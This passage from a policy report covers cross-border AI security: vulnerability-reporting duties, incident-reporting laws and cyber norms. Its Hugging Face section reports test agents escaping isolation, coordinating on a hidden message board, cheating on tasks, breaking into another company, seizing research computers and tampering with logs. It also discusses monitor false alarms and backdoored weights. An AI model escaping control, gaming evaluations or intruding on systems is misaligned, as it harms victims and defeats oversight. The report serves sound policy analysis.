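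A national centre could solve these problems only for its own country. An American law that kept a company's reports out of American courts would not keep them out of French courts. An international centre would need similar promises from every government whose courts could hear a case, or it would have to limit itself to information that nobody would mind having used in court.

### Reporting duties in the EU and China

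Traditionally, vendors decided whether to tell a government about a flaw. The EU and China now require vendors to report some flaws, but on different terms.

| | EU: Cyber Resilience Act | China: vulnerability rules of 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws covered | Those that attackers are already exploiting | All those that a provider learns of in its products |
| First report | Within 24 hours | Within two days |
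| Recipient | A national CSIRT and ENISA | The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology |
| Later reports | Details within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix | Not on a fixed schedule |
| Passing it on | The CSIRT informs those of other affected member states, but may delay for security reasons | Nobody may give an unpublished flaw to a foreign organisation other than the product's provider |

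The European reporting duty is deliberately narrow. A manufacturer must report a flaw only when it has reliable evidence that an attacker has exploited the flaw, so it might not have to report a failed attempt. While the law was still a draft, dozens of security specialists warned that it would create a collection of information on unpatched flaws that spies would want to steal. Legislators kept the 24-hour deadline but let CSIRTs hold back sensitive reports.

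Under the Chinese rules, the government learns of flaws much earlier, often before a fix exists. The rules' stated purpose is to get flaws fixed and prevent people from selling or misusing them, and early notice can also help the government protect its own networks. But the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, concluded in 2023 that the reports also reach the Ministry of State Security, which hacks foreign targets. American agencies hoard flaws too, as the 2017 worm showed, but American law does not require every vendor to report flaws to them.

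China has also put pressure on people who find flaws in other organisations' products. In late 2021, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud company discovered a severe flaw in Log4j, a component used in a huge number of programs. The engineer followed the practice of coordinated disclosure and reported the flaw to the American foundation that maintains Log4j. The ministry suspended a partnership with the company for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry about the flaw.

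Suppose a router manufacturer sells in Shanghai and Hamburg, and a researcher tells it about a flaw that nobody has exploited. The manufacturer must inform the Chinese ministry within two days, but has no duty to inform any European authority. If the fix takes two months, then for most of that time the Chinese government knows how to break into routers in Hamburg, while the German CSIRT does not. If Chinese intelligence used the flaw, Germany would find out only when somebody noticed an attack.

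The EU could also require reports of every unexploited flaw, but then European intelligence services might be tempted in the same way, and thieves would have a second list to steal. The narrower reporting duty seems wiser, even though the EU learns of fewer flaws. The Chinese ban on sharing would also limit any international centre for AI. A Chinese researcher could tell an American developer about a flaw in the developer's own model, but could not tell a centre that other developers belonged to.

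### Thousands of flaws in a month

The PHP response to two flaws took 71 days. Suppose a company's AI system reports 3,000 suspected flaws in widely used software in one month, and 2,700 of them are real. If maintainers can together fix 20 a day, fixing them all will take 135 days. If each unfixed flaw also has a 1 in 1,000 chance every day of being found by an attacker with a similar system, attackers would find about 175 of the flaws before maintainers fixed them.

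The order in which maintainers fix the flaws matters a great deal. Suppose 100 of the flaws are as dangerous as the ones in PHP. If maintainers work through the list at random, attackers will probably find six or seven of those 100 before they are fixed. If maintainers start with the worst, they finish all 100 in five days, and attackers will probably find none before then. Five days is optimistic, because the worst flaws may also be the hardest to fix, as PHP's were.

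The company should therefore check the reports itself, remove duplicates and send each maintainer the most dangerous flaws first, preferably with a proposed fix. Sending everything at once would give maintainers more than they can handle. OpenAI itself argues that defenders are already overwhelmed by the number of findings, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Refocuses Cybersecurity Efforts on Patching Over Discovery*. A coordinating CSIRT should get the flaws in shared components and any flaws whose reports maintainers have not answered.

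Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes a five-stage process that OpenAI proposed in October for the most serious flaws:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw and build a fix, using frontier models to look for ways around it.
2. Some affected organisations get a head start. A hosting provider might test a temporary protection, for example.
3. The responders bring in governments.
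4. Maintainers tell more distributors, providers and operators.
5. After the release, the responders publish guidance and help operators to install the fix.

How early an organisation hears about a flaw would depend on whom it protects, how long it needs to act and whether it can keep the flaw secret. The maintainers would make the final decision. These criteria are sensible, and they don't give any government the right to hear first. But in the PHP case, the responders went to the White House, CISA and "international partners", and a Kenyan CSIRT cannot be sure it would be among those partners next time. An international body could help by agreeing in advance which national teams hear about a flaw and when.

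During the delay, a dishonest employee at the AI company or any recipient could sell the list of 2,700 flaws. An intelligence service could steal it, or a law could require a recipient to hand over part of it. Criminals could also find the same flaws with their own model, as Wiz did with PHP's flaws for legitimate purposes. The list would need at least as much protection as the weights of the model that found the flaws.

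The danger increases for many users once the fix is public, because attackers can compare the old code with the new and work out what was wrong. Estonian officials and security specialists report in *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* (Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues, 2026) that the time between publication and exploitation has fallen from months to days, and sometimes hours. Aspen Digital, an American policy programme, argues that disclosing flaws methodically and patching them weeks or months later is "no match" for attackers with AI. The delay is a problem, but temporary protections and automatic updates would help more than publishing flaws without a fix, which would only give those attackers a head start.

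OpenAI has sketched a system that would continuously scan the whole internet and either alert the owners of vulnerable websites or patch the sites itself. Alerts across borders should cause few problems. But changing somebody's computer without permission is a crime in many countries, even if the change is an improvement, and a faulty patch could take a foreign hospital offline. Governments would have to agree on who could authorise such repairs and who would pay for mistakes.

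### The Five Eyes warning and OpenAI's blueprint

The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries issued a joint public warning on 22 June 2026 that frontier AI would transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote, according to *Five Eyes alliance warns frontier AI cyber threats are ‘months’ away* (Stanciuc, 2026). They expected models capable of serious harm to be publicly available within months. Five months later, the NCSC reported a marked rise in attacks, which supports the forecast, although those attackers mostly used cheap models and known weaknesses.

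*Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the agencies told organisations to disconnect systems that need no connection, install patches faster, deal with unsupported software, tighten control over who can log in, and rehearse for a breach. Anyone can use this advice, including countries outside the alliance, but it is general enough that a well-run company would already have known it. The alliance shares its more valuable intelligence, such as which groups are attacking and how, through closed channels.

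OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, argues that defenders have a brief advantage while the best models are not yet widely available. The company supports the argument with its own failure, the break-in at Hugging Face. It wants governments to require developers, model hosts, businesses that offer AI to customers, and users to each secure the systems they control. It also wants governments to give defenders access to advanced AI and help pay for neglected maintenance and recovery.

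The PHP case supports the point about maintenance. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the rest, because it sells AI to defenders and because new duties for hosting firms could burden companies that offer competing open models. But attackers use such hosts, so the duties may still be justified. Their value would depend on whether countries adopted similar ones, since an attacker can easily rent a model from a host abroad.

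### Small trusted groups or wide membership

Each additional recipient of a secret increases the risk of a leak. If each independently has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with 10 recipients and 63% with 100. Trusted recipients can leak secrets, as well as spies. According to the PHP Foundation, Chainguard was a trusted distributor that released a fix to its own users too early.

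Information about an unfixed vulnerability protects nobody unless it is shared, and recipients differ greatly in how many people they can protect. A company like Cloudflare can shield a huge number of websites by adding one filter, while an individual website's owner can mostly shield only that site. Only the maintainers of the affected software and a few organisations like Cloudflare should therefore hear about a vulnerability before a fix exists.

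Developers face a similar choice about who gets access to the tools that find flaws. Anthropic's Project Glasswing began with selected organisations, while OpenAI, in its April 2026 action plan, preferred to vet many more defenders and give the more trusted ones more capable models, as TechInformed reports. Wider access lets more people fix flaws, but it also increases the risk that a user will misuse the model or have their password stolen by someone who would.

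Threat intelligence is better suited to sharing among many members. A blocked address or a description of a new kind of attack quickly loses its value, and warning 500 organisations takes little more work than warning five. Teams can remove the details that would expose a source and send the rest to everyone.

Flaws in a model's behaviour need a different compromise, because there may never be a fix to wait for. Businesses that use the model need to know about the weakness so that they can limit what their AI assistants are allowed to do, but they do not need the exact text that triggers it. Developers of similar models need that text, and they are few enough to keep it reasonably safe.

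Small groups could include one trusted CSIRT from each region without growing much, so that the countries with the weakest defences are not left out. An African coordinator that received the PHP fix under embargo could have prepared instructions for power companies and hospitals in neighbouring countries, and released them at the same time as everyone else.

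## Reporting and responding to AI security incidents across borders

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its servers, but it did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI realised only on 20 July that its own agents were responsible. Governments require companies to report incidents partly to shorten such delays. Several reporting laws now cover AI developers, but none of the main ones requires anyone to warn a government outside the EU.

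### From detection to joint response

An international response usually depends on a chain of people, and a delay by any of them holds up the rest:

1. Somebody detects the attack. This may be the victim, an outside researcher or the developer of the model behind it.
2. The staff who noticed it tell colleagues who have the authority to act.
3. The organisation reports to a national CSIRT or regulator.
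4. That authority decides whether the incident meets an escalation threshold, the condition at which it must inform other governments or an international body.
5. Teams in the affected countries share evidence, block the attack and warn the people it may reach next.

Most laws set a deadline only for reporting to the national authority, so a 24-hour deadline achieves little if the company took two months to recognise the problem.

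AI also changes who can stop an attack. A CSIRT can help a victim block an intruder's internet address, but if the intruder is a model running on its developer's computers, the developer can switch it off. It is therefore important to find the developer quickly. If the attacker runs a stolen or open-weight model, responders may have nobody to contact except the company that rents out the computers.

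Gomez and colleagues point out that developers usually see the warning signs first and have the least incentive to report them. The people who could judge the harm often know nothing about its cause. These two problems are the main argument for making reporting compulsory.

### Triggers and deadlines

In July 2025, only China and the EU required reports of incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California has since introduced its own requirement. European cybersecurity law is older than these requirements and covers many of the organisations that AI might be used to attack. The table compares these rules with two treaties from other fields.

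| Rule | Trigger | First deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A "serious incident" involving one of the largest models | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU code of practice | The same, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the incident | AI Office |
| NIS2 | An incident that causes, or could cause, severe disruption or considerable damage | 24 hours | National CSIRT or regulator |
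| DORA, the EU's law on digital security in finance | A "major" incident at a financial firm | 4 hours after the firm classifies it as major, and within 24 hours of noticing it | Financial regulator |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State emergency office |
| International Health Regulations | One of four listed diseases, or an event that meets two of four tests | 48 hours to assess, then 24 hours to notify | World Health Organization |
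| Nuclear notification convention, 1986 | A release of radioactive material that may endanger another state | Immediately | States at risk, directly or through the IAEA |

The AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, which DLA Piper (2025) lists as death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Many of these terms have no precise definition. The European Commission has published a reporting template and made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

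The voluntary code of practice sets more exact deadlines. Signatories, which include OpenAI and Anthropic, must report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights, within five. They have ten days to report a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. They must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident. Article 73 separately requires reporting for high-risk systems, but it will have little to apply to until the EU's postponed rules on those systems take effect.

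NIS2 is better suited to an attack in progress. The 24-hour warning can be very short, but in it the organisation must say whether it suspects a malicious act and whether other countries may be affected. It must then send a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. If the incident concerns other member states, the national authority must inform them and ENISA, but countries outside the EU have no similar protection.

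DORA uses numerical thresholds instead of vague terms. Gomez and colleagues list several, including 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption, two affected member states and €100,000 in losses. Firms must also add up related incidents with the same cause. If attackers use one flaw to break into a bank twelve times and expose 10,000 clients each time, the bank must count 120,000 affected clients, which exceeds the client threshold even though no single break-in does. This rule would not catch an attacker who used one AI model against forty small firms in ten countries, because each firm counts only its own losses.

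Under SB 53, California may pass the incident reports it receives to the federal government but does not have to, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Developers and members of the public file reports through the same portal, run by the California Office of Emergency Services. The contents stay out of public records, and companies may black out trade secrets even in the copies that legislators see, according to CalMatters (2025). The state will publish its first report on these incidents in 2027.

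Since November 2025, a general cybersecurity rule in China has required network operators to report more serious incidents to the authorities within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure to do so within one hour. Chinese officials probably hear about a serious attack sooner than California officials do, but the rule does not require them to tell other countries.

### Disease outbreaks and nuclear accidents

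The International Health Regulations bind nearly every state and require each to keep a contact point that the World Health Organization (WHO) can reach at any hour. States must notify WHO of even a single mild case of smallpox, wild polio, SARS or a new type of human influenza. They must also report any other event that their officials judge to meet at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual, it might spread abroad, or it might lead other countries to restrict travel or trade.

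The WHO can also act on rumours. If it learns of an outbreak from a newspaper or another government, it can ask the state concerned to verify the report, and the state has 24 hours to give a first reply. An international office with a similar power could have helped Hugging Face in July. It could have described the intrusion to the government of every country with a frontier developer and asked each to check.

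Reporting an incident can harm the country that reports it. In November 2021, South African scientists quickly identified the Omicron variant of the coronavirus and their government reported it. Within days, many countries had banned travellers from southern Africa. A government might expect its developers to lose foreign customers if it reported an AI incident, which would give it a reason to delay.

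The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet Union announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. In response to this delay, states agreed on the nuclear convention within five months. It requires states to report a release that might matter for another state's safety, even without proof that anyone has been hurt. States may choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons.

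Radiation revealed the Chernobyl accident to other countries, but copying a file of model weights leaves no trace that a neighbouring country could measure. Even when there is physical evidence, governments do not always admit to an accident. In 2017, stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that there had been an accident.

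Both treaties also rely on governments knowing what has happened. A doctor in a public hospital can report a strange illness, and most countries license and inspect their reactors. AI developers are private companies, and the US government has no general power to make them report. An AI treaty modeled on either one would first need national reporting laws, especially in the United States.

### A test of ten incidents

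Gomez and colleagues designed a test for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, based partly on health, finance and nuclear rules. It has eight criteria, which an assessor applies in order:

1. AI helped to cause the incident.
2. No existing legal exclusion applies, for instance for military uses.
3. The incident involves help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights, or a developer's loss of control. Any of these triggers escalation at once, even if no harm has followed yet.
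4. The incident shares a cause with earlier ones. If so, the assessor judges them as a group.
5. It has caused a recognised kind of harm that reaches at least level 4, "severe", on a five-level scale.
6. Containing it requires international coordination.
7. Permanent damage in one country has effects in others.
8. It was a near miss that exposed a weakness in other systems or countries.

"Escalate" means that countries should coordinate a response. "Alert" means that they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means that no international response is necessary. The study then applied the criteria to ten cases:

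| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| State-sponsored espionage with Claude Code | Escalate |
| Sexualised images of real people made with the chatbot Grok | Escalate |
| Exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert |
| Psychological harm to chatbot users | Escalate |
| Coding agent's public attack on a software maintainer | Alert |
| Alleged plot to use the poison ricin in India | Discard |
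| Israeli military's use of AI to choose targets | Discard |
| OpenAI's alleged failure to warn police about a future school shooter | Discard |
| Influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence | Escalate |
| Russian-linked websites that planted propaganda in AI training data | Escalate |

The ricin plot failed the test because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. In the school shooting, AI might have helped detect the danger but was not a cause. The targeting case fell under the military exclusion.

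Gomez and colleagues conclude that triggers depend on definitions of what counts as an incident and how to measure harm, and that those definitions depend on data that somebody can collect. A gap in the definitions or the data makes whatever depends on them unworkable. For example, California's rule on stolen weights depends on harm that the developer usually cannot see.

They also identify four design patterns that cause existing laws to miss incidents:

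- Some triggers wait for harm when the danger is already clear.
- Most rules assess each incident alone, so they miss many small harms with one cause. Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour at its peak, but no single image would have seemed an international matter.
- Some legal thresholds are impossible to apply in practice. A developer has no measure of "serious harm to a person's health". Parts of SB 53 have the opposite problem, since they are precise but start at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
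- Reporting systems expect an event with a beginning and an end. OpenAI has estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking, and no particular day is the day to report it.

The California rule also illustrates the first pattern, and it is even weaker than the study suggests. Gomez and colleagues quote wording that includes property damage, but that wording comes from SB 53's whistleblower protections. The definition that governs companies' reports includes only death and bodily injury, so a company might never have to report that a thief used its stolen model to empty thousands of bank accounts.

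The study is a little too critical of Europe. It correctly finds that nearly all of the AI Act's incident categories require harm to have happened, but the code of practice requires signatories to report theft of model weights within five days. The code's weakness is that developers can decline to sign it.

For the fourth pattern, the study proposes that regulators treat AI-assisted hacking as banks treat fraud. Banks accept a normal level of fraud and raise the alarm when losses depart from it. In November, Britain's NCSC reported a rise in the rate of attacks, which no individual victim could have seen.

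The ten cases illustrate how the criteria work but don't establish how well they work. Gomez and colleagues chose the cases to cover different risks, so the five escalations don't indicate how many real incidents should be escalated. All ten were already public, so somebody had detected them. Few were unimportant, so the sample can't be used to estimate how many false alarms the criteria would raise. Gomez and colleagues also applied the criteria themselves, and they acknowledge that other assessors might have decided differently.

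Some of the results depend heavily on judgement. The study reports that the Grok images and the psychological harm both escalated because of their severity, but that neither reached level 4 in any category on its numerical scale. Only about four of the ten cases concern AI security, and none involves stolen weights or an agent breaking into another company. The rule for immediate escalation, which matters most for security, is therefore the least tested.

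### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The models ran with reduced safeguards in an environment designed to isolate them from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main account of the incident, agents found ways out, left messages for each other on an internal system and began to work together. They broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers.

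Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) partly checked this account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of their findings, about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on every task, and they then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept the result. OpenAI says the break-in did not benefit most of the agents, because they already had the correct answer and wrongly believed that the scoring system would reject it.

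The delays matter more for reporting law than the agents' motives do:

- In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. The managers who later handled the security response did not understand how significant this was.
- On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded an internal system. Security staff repaired it by 8 July, and the tests resumed.
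- Between 10 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, took a limited amount of private data and obtained passwords to other systems.
- On 16 July, Hugging Face announced the intrusion. It had also reported it to the police, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).
- On 19 July, a security alert at OpenAI led to an investigation. By then, agents had taken control of a group of OpenAI's own research computers.
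- On 20 July, OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in, and on 21 July it said so publicly.

About eight weeks passed between the first sign and OpenAI's discovery of the break-in, so the longest delay came before any legal deadline could have started. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. However, OpenAI improved the system after the incident using what it had learned, which weakens this evidence.

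Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, doubts that such monitoring works well at scale. Suppose 100 of a million test runs involve an attack, and a monitor catches 95 of them but also flags one harmless run in a thousand. Staff would receive about 1,100 alerts, more than 90% of them false. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a good rule if such alerts are rare, but if they are common, staff may dismiss them too easily.

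### Who had to report it

The table applies each rule to the incident. It counts OpenAI's deadlines from 20 July and Hugging Face's from 16 July, although Hugging Face must have known somewhat earlier. It omits DORA because neither company is a financial firm.

| Rule | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Does another state learn of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | OpenAI to the AI Office, if the Act applies | Without undue delay | EU authorities do; others only by agreement |
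| Code of practice | OpenAI to the AI Office | 25 July | As above |
| NIS2 | Hugging Face to a national CSIRT, if it counts as a cloud provider | 17 July | Affected EU members do |
| SB 53 | OpenAI to California, if the incident qualifies | 4 August | No duty to tell any |
| A treaty like the health regulations | US government to an international body | About three days after it learns of the incident | Yes, through that body |
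| A treaty like the nuclear convention | US government to the states at risk | Immediately | Yes, if they are at risk |

OpenAI reported the break-in to the AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Küsters thinks it probably did not, because the EU AI Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market and an unreleased research model was mainly responsible. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

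The case for a duty to report is stronger because the incident involved a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale in Europe, as the European DIGITAL SME Alliance points out. OpenAI found that agents running this model had copied private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. If only the research model had been involved, Europe's right to a report would have been much more doubtful, although Hugging Face would have suffered almost the same harm. A reporting duty should not depend on which of a developer's models was involved.

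OpenAI seems to interpret its duty narrowly. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the company had not formally told the AI Office about two other incidents. In one, agents used a German-language website as a message board. In the other, according to independent researchers, agents targeted a public software registry in May, partly by trying to exploit a flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm any attempted attack.

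The AI Office later sent formal questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. One of Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Office had judged the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The Office received its enforcement powers only in August, after both incidents.

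In California, a duty to report was doubtful in July but looks more likely now. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that three of SB 53's four kinds of incident require actual harm, which leaves only the fourth, deception by a model. For deception to count, the model must have used deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to elicit such behavior, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. They were uncertain whether each condition was met and thought the last was the hardest to meet.

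They wrote before the August reports. Greenblatt mentions attempts to tamper with logs, which looks much like deception, and OpenAI has called the incident a "warning shot" for the world, so it would be awkward for the company to argue that the risk had not increased. But a law that becomes clear only after a month's investigation does not help people who need a warning on the first day. California would also have learned very little from the report, which requires little more than a date and a short description.

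No rule required anyone to tell Britain, Japan or Kenya about the incident. The agents had also used accounts on four other online services, and OpenAI (2026) promised to notify their owners directly. The AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with non-EU countries that have signed a confidentiality agreement, and Arnold and Llerena urge the United States to seek one. A treaty like the health regulations would have gone further, but only after the US government knew about the incident. Under the test designed by Gomez and colleagues, the case would have qualified for immediate escalation because the developer had lost control.

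### The Paris Declaration

Nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) on 9 November 2026. The governments were Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

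The declaration's signatories commit to developing a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They accept that everyone involved in AI is responsible according to their role, and developers promise to be able to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. The signatories also commit to sharing information, reporting incidents and building early warning systems.

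The wording on reporting is better than most existing law in one respect. It covers serious cyber incidents, incidents in which humans lose control of an AI system, and "other material precursor signals of serious harm", so a stolen model or an escaped agent would count before anyone had been hurt. Governments also promise employees safe channels for raising concerns, which might have helped if any OpenAI employee had concerns in May.

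The commitment itself is much weaker. The signatories only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements and exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The declaration has no deadline, form or secretariat, and no list of contacts that OpenAI could use if the Hugging Face incident happened again.

The United States and China, which discuss AI risks with each other separately, did not sign the declaration. Germany, India, the EU as a body, Google, Meta and all Chinese developers are also missing. The declaration gives no reasons for these absences. The American government's absence matters most for incident reporting because OpenAI and Anthropic are American. They can promise to inform the nine governments, but no government that signed can compel them to do so in California. Still, companies that signed would find it embarrassing to hide an incident from their co-signatories,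 especially if a co-signatory was the victim.

### Extending CSIRT networks or creating a new body

Governments that want more than this could add AI incidents to the work of existing CSIRT networks or create an international body specifically for AI incidents.

CSIRTs already have staff on duty at night, secure channels and trusted colleagues abroad. In the EU, they belong to a formal network, and a second network brings together senior officials during large-scale crises. Victims could ask CSIRTs for help without knowing whether AI was involved. This is a considerable advantage, since Hugging Face recognised its intruder as an AI agent but could not tell whose it was. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) similarly proposes that countries name contact points, agree on the basic contents of a report, build secure channels on existing arrangements and practise together.

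One objection is that CSIRTs know computers and networks better than they know models. They could remove an agent from a server, but might not be able to judge whether other copies of the same model would behave the same way. Governments that have an AI security institute could lend them specialists from it.

Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy*, find that India's rules on cyberattacks and data breaches miss AI failures that involve no attack, such as a spam filter that blocks legitimate calls. This gap matters for AI policy in general but much less for security. Their remedy also supports using existing rules and institutions, since they would extend India's telecoms rules and give the incident data to a current government body.

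A harder objection is that a foreign developer might hesitate to describe a new attack method to a national team whose colleagues in intelligence could use it. Britain's NCSC belongs to an intelligence agency, and some other national teams have close links to one. CSIRT networks also exclude some countries for political reasons, as FIRST did when it suspended Russia.

A separate AI body could keep its distance from intelligence services and compare incidents at different developers. It could also investigate causes, which CSIRTs seldom have time to do thoroughly. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to establish which safeguards were active, how an agent's reasoning developed and whether particular training had encouraged the behaviour. A full investigation could take weeks or months, but a narrower first report could provide the basic facts.

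Supporters of such a body often cite aviation, where investigators study accidents and near misses to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. But no world organisation investigates air crashes. Under common international rules, the country where the crash happened normally leads, and the countries where the aircraft was built and registered may send representatives. AI security institutes could adopt similar rules without creating a new organisation.

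A separate body would have considerable drawbacks. It would take years to build, and a company might have to write another report while still fighting an attack. A&O Shearman notes that the same event can already trigger duties under several EU laws, and that the AI Act includes provisions to limit the overlap. A central archive of new attack methods would attract spies. If the United States stayed out, investigators would lack access to most of the companies whose records they needed.

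Extending the CSIRT networks is the better choice for emergency response, because speed matters most and the teams already exist. The Paris signatories could start with a list of contacts and a short list of events that always require a warning, such as stolen weights or an AI agent operating uncontrolled on the internet. Investigation can follow weeks later. The AI security institutes could conduct it jointly under rules like those for aviation accidents, although investigating an American developer would still require the developer's consent or the US government's help.

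## Rules and communication channels between states

When a criminal breaks into an AI developer's systems, the victim's government can mostly leave the matter to police and incident response teams. If the intruder worked for another government, the victim's government also has to decide whether that government broke a rule and how to respond without starting a larger conflict. States negotiated rules on cyberattacks long before today's AI models existed. The rules that fit AI best are voluntary, and states disagree about what the binding rules mean.

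### The UN's voluntary norms

In 2015, experts from 20 governments, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on 11 norms of responsible state behaviour in cyberspace. The UN General Assembly then called on all states to be guided by them. A state that ignores a norm has not necessarily broken the law, though several norms overlap with legal duties. None of them mentions AI, but four subjects they cover bear on it directly:

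| Subject | What the norms ask of states | What this would require for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure | Protect your own, do not unlawfully damage anyone else's, and answer requests for help | Keep state-run AI agents from damaging foreign power grids, and help to stop an agent on your territory that is attacking one |
| Supply chains | Keep products trustworthy, and try to prevent the spread of malicious tools and harmful hidden functions | Plant no backdoors in models or training data, and help developers to keep others from doing so |
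| Response teams | Do not attack another state's CSIRTs or use your own for attacks | Leave alone the AI tools that foreign CSIRTs rely on, and do not use your own CSIRT to collect model flaws for your hackers |
| Vulnerability reporting | Encourage responsible reporting and share remedies | Protect researchers who report flaws in models, and tell foreign users how to limit the harm |

The norm against damaging critical infrastructure covers only damage that would already break international law, so it hardly restrains a government that considers its operation lawful. Each state also decides which infrastructure is critical. A government could include frontier developers, but the norm still might not cover theft of their model weights, because copying a file does not damage it. The supply-chain norm fits AI better, since its phrase "harmful hidden functions" fairly describes backdoors in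 models.

The norms have a poor record of restraining states. On 23 December 2015, the day the General Assembly adopted its resolution, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. A Russian expert had helped write the norms, yet American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. The norms do little for the victims of such attacks, but supporters reply that having agreed wording makes it easier for other governments to organise condemnation.

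### A state's duty to control its territory

Since 2013, UN expert groups that included the main powers have accepted that international law, including the UN Charter, applies in cyberspace, but they have not settled how it applies. Russia wants a new treaty and China is sympathetic, partly because both fear that applying the existing law on self-defence would legitimise military responses by states that are good at tracing attacks. The United States and most European governments say existing law is enough, and worry that a treaty would help governments control what their citizens read and write.

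In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice said that no state may knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. It held Albania responsible after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, because Albania must have known about the mines and had failed to warn the ships. The court did not find that Albania had laid them. States disagree about whether this duty applies to cyberspace, and the dispute matters particularly for AI agents. France, Germany and the Netherlands apply it there. Britain and Israel doubt that it is binding in cyberspace, and point out that the UN's version is only a voluntary norm.

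EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent reached non-public parts of an Australian government Medicare statistics service in June, during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed individual patients' records. A private company's conduct is not legally its government's conduct unless the government directed or controlled it, so the United States did not itself intrude on Australia. The United States could be responsible only if it knew about the intrusion and failed to stop it, and there is no sign that it knew.

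Even a binding duty would therefore not have helped Australia on the first day. If the agent had kept going after Australia complained, however, the duty would have required the United States to take reasonable steps to stop it. A country that hosts many data centres would carry most of this burden, which gives the United States a reason to prefer the voluntary version. The UN's experts tried to address such worries in 2021 by agreeing that states need not monitor everything on their networks.

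The voluntary norm also leaves a gap for AI agents. It refers to "internationally wrongful acts", which strictly speaking only states can commit, and a company's runaway agent may harm another country without any state having done wrong. The norm on answering requests for help is more useful here because it covers malicious activity from a state's territory whoever is behind it. But it applies only to attacks on critical infrastructure, and somebody could still argue that an agent with no human instructions is not malicious.

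### Copied weights and altered weights

An intelligence service that breaks into a foreign developer's network could copy the weights of a frontier model and leave. It could instead secretly alter the weights so that the model inserts a security flaw whenever an electricity company asks it to write control software. The law may treat these two operations differently, even if the intrusions look the same.

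Copying resembles ordinary espionage. No general treaty forbids states to spy on each other in peacetime, and nearly every state that can spy does. States punish each other's spies under national law but seldom argue that spying itself breaks international law. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a group of legal scholars' interpretation of how international law applies to cyber operations, concluded that espionage is not unlawful in itself, although the method used may break the law.

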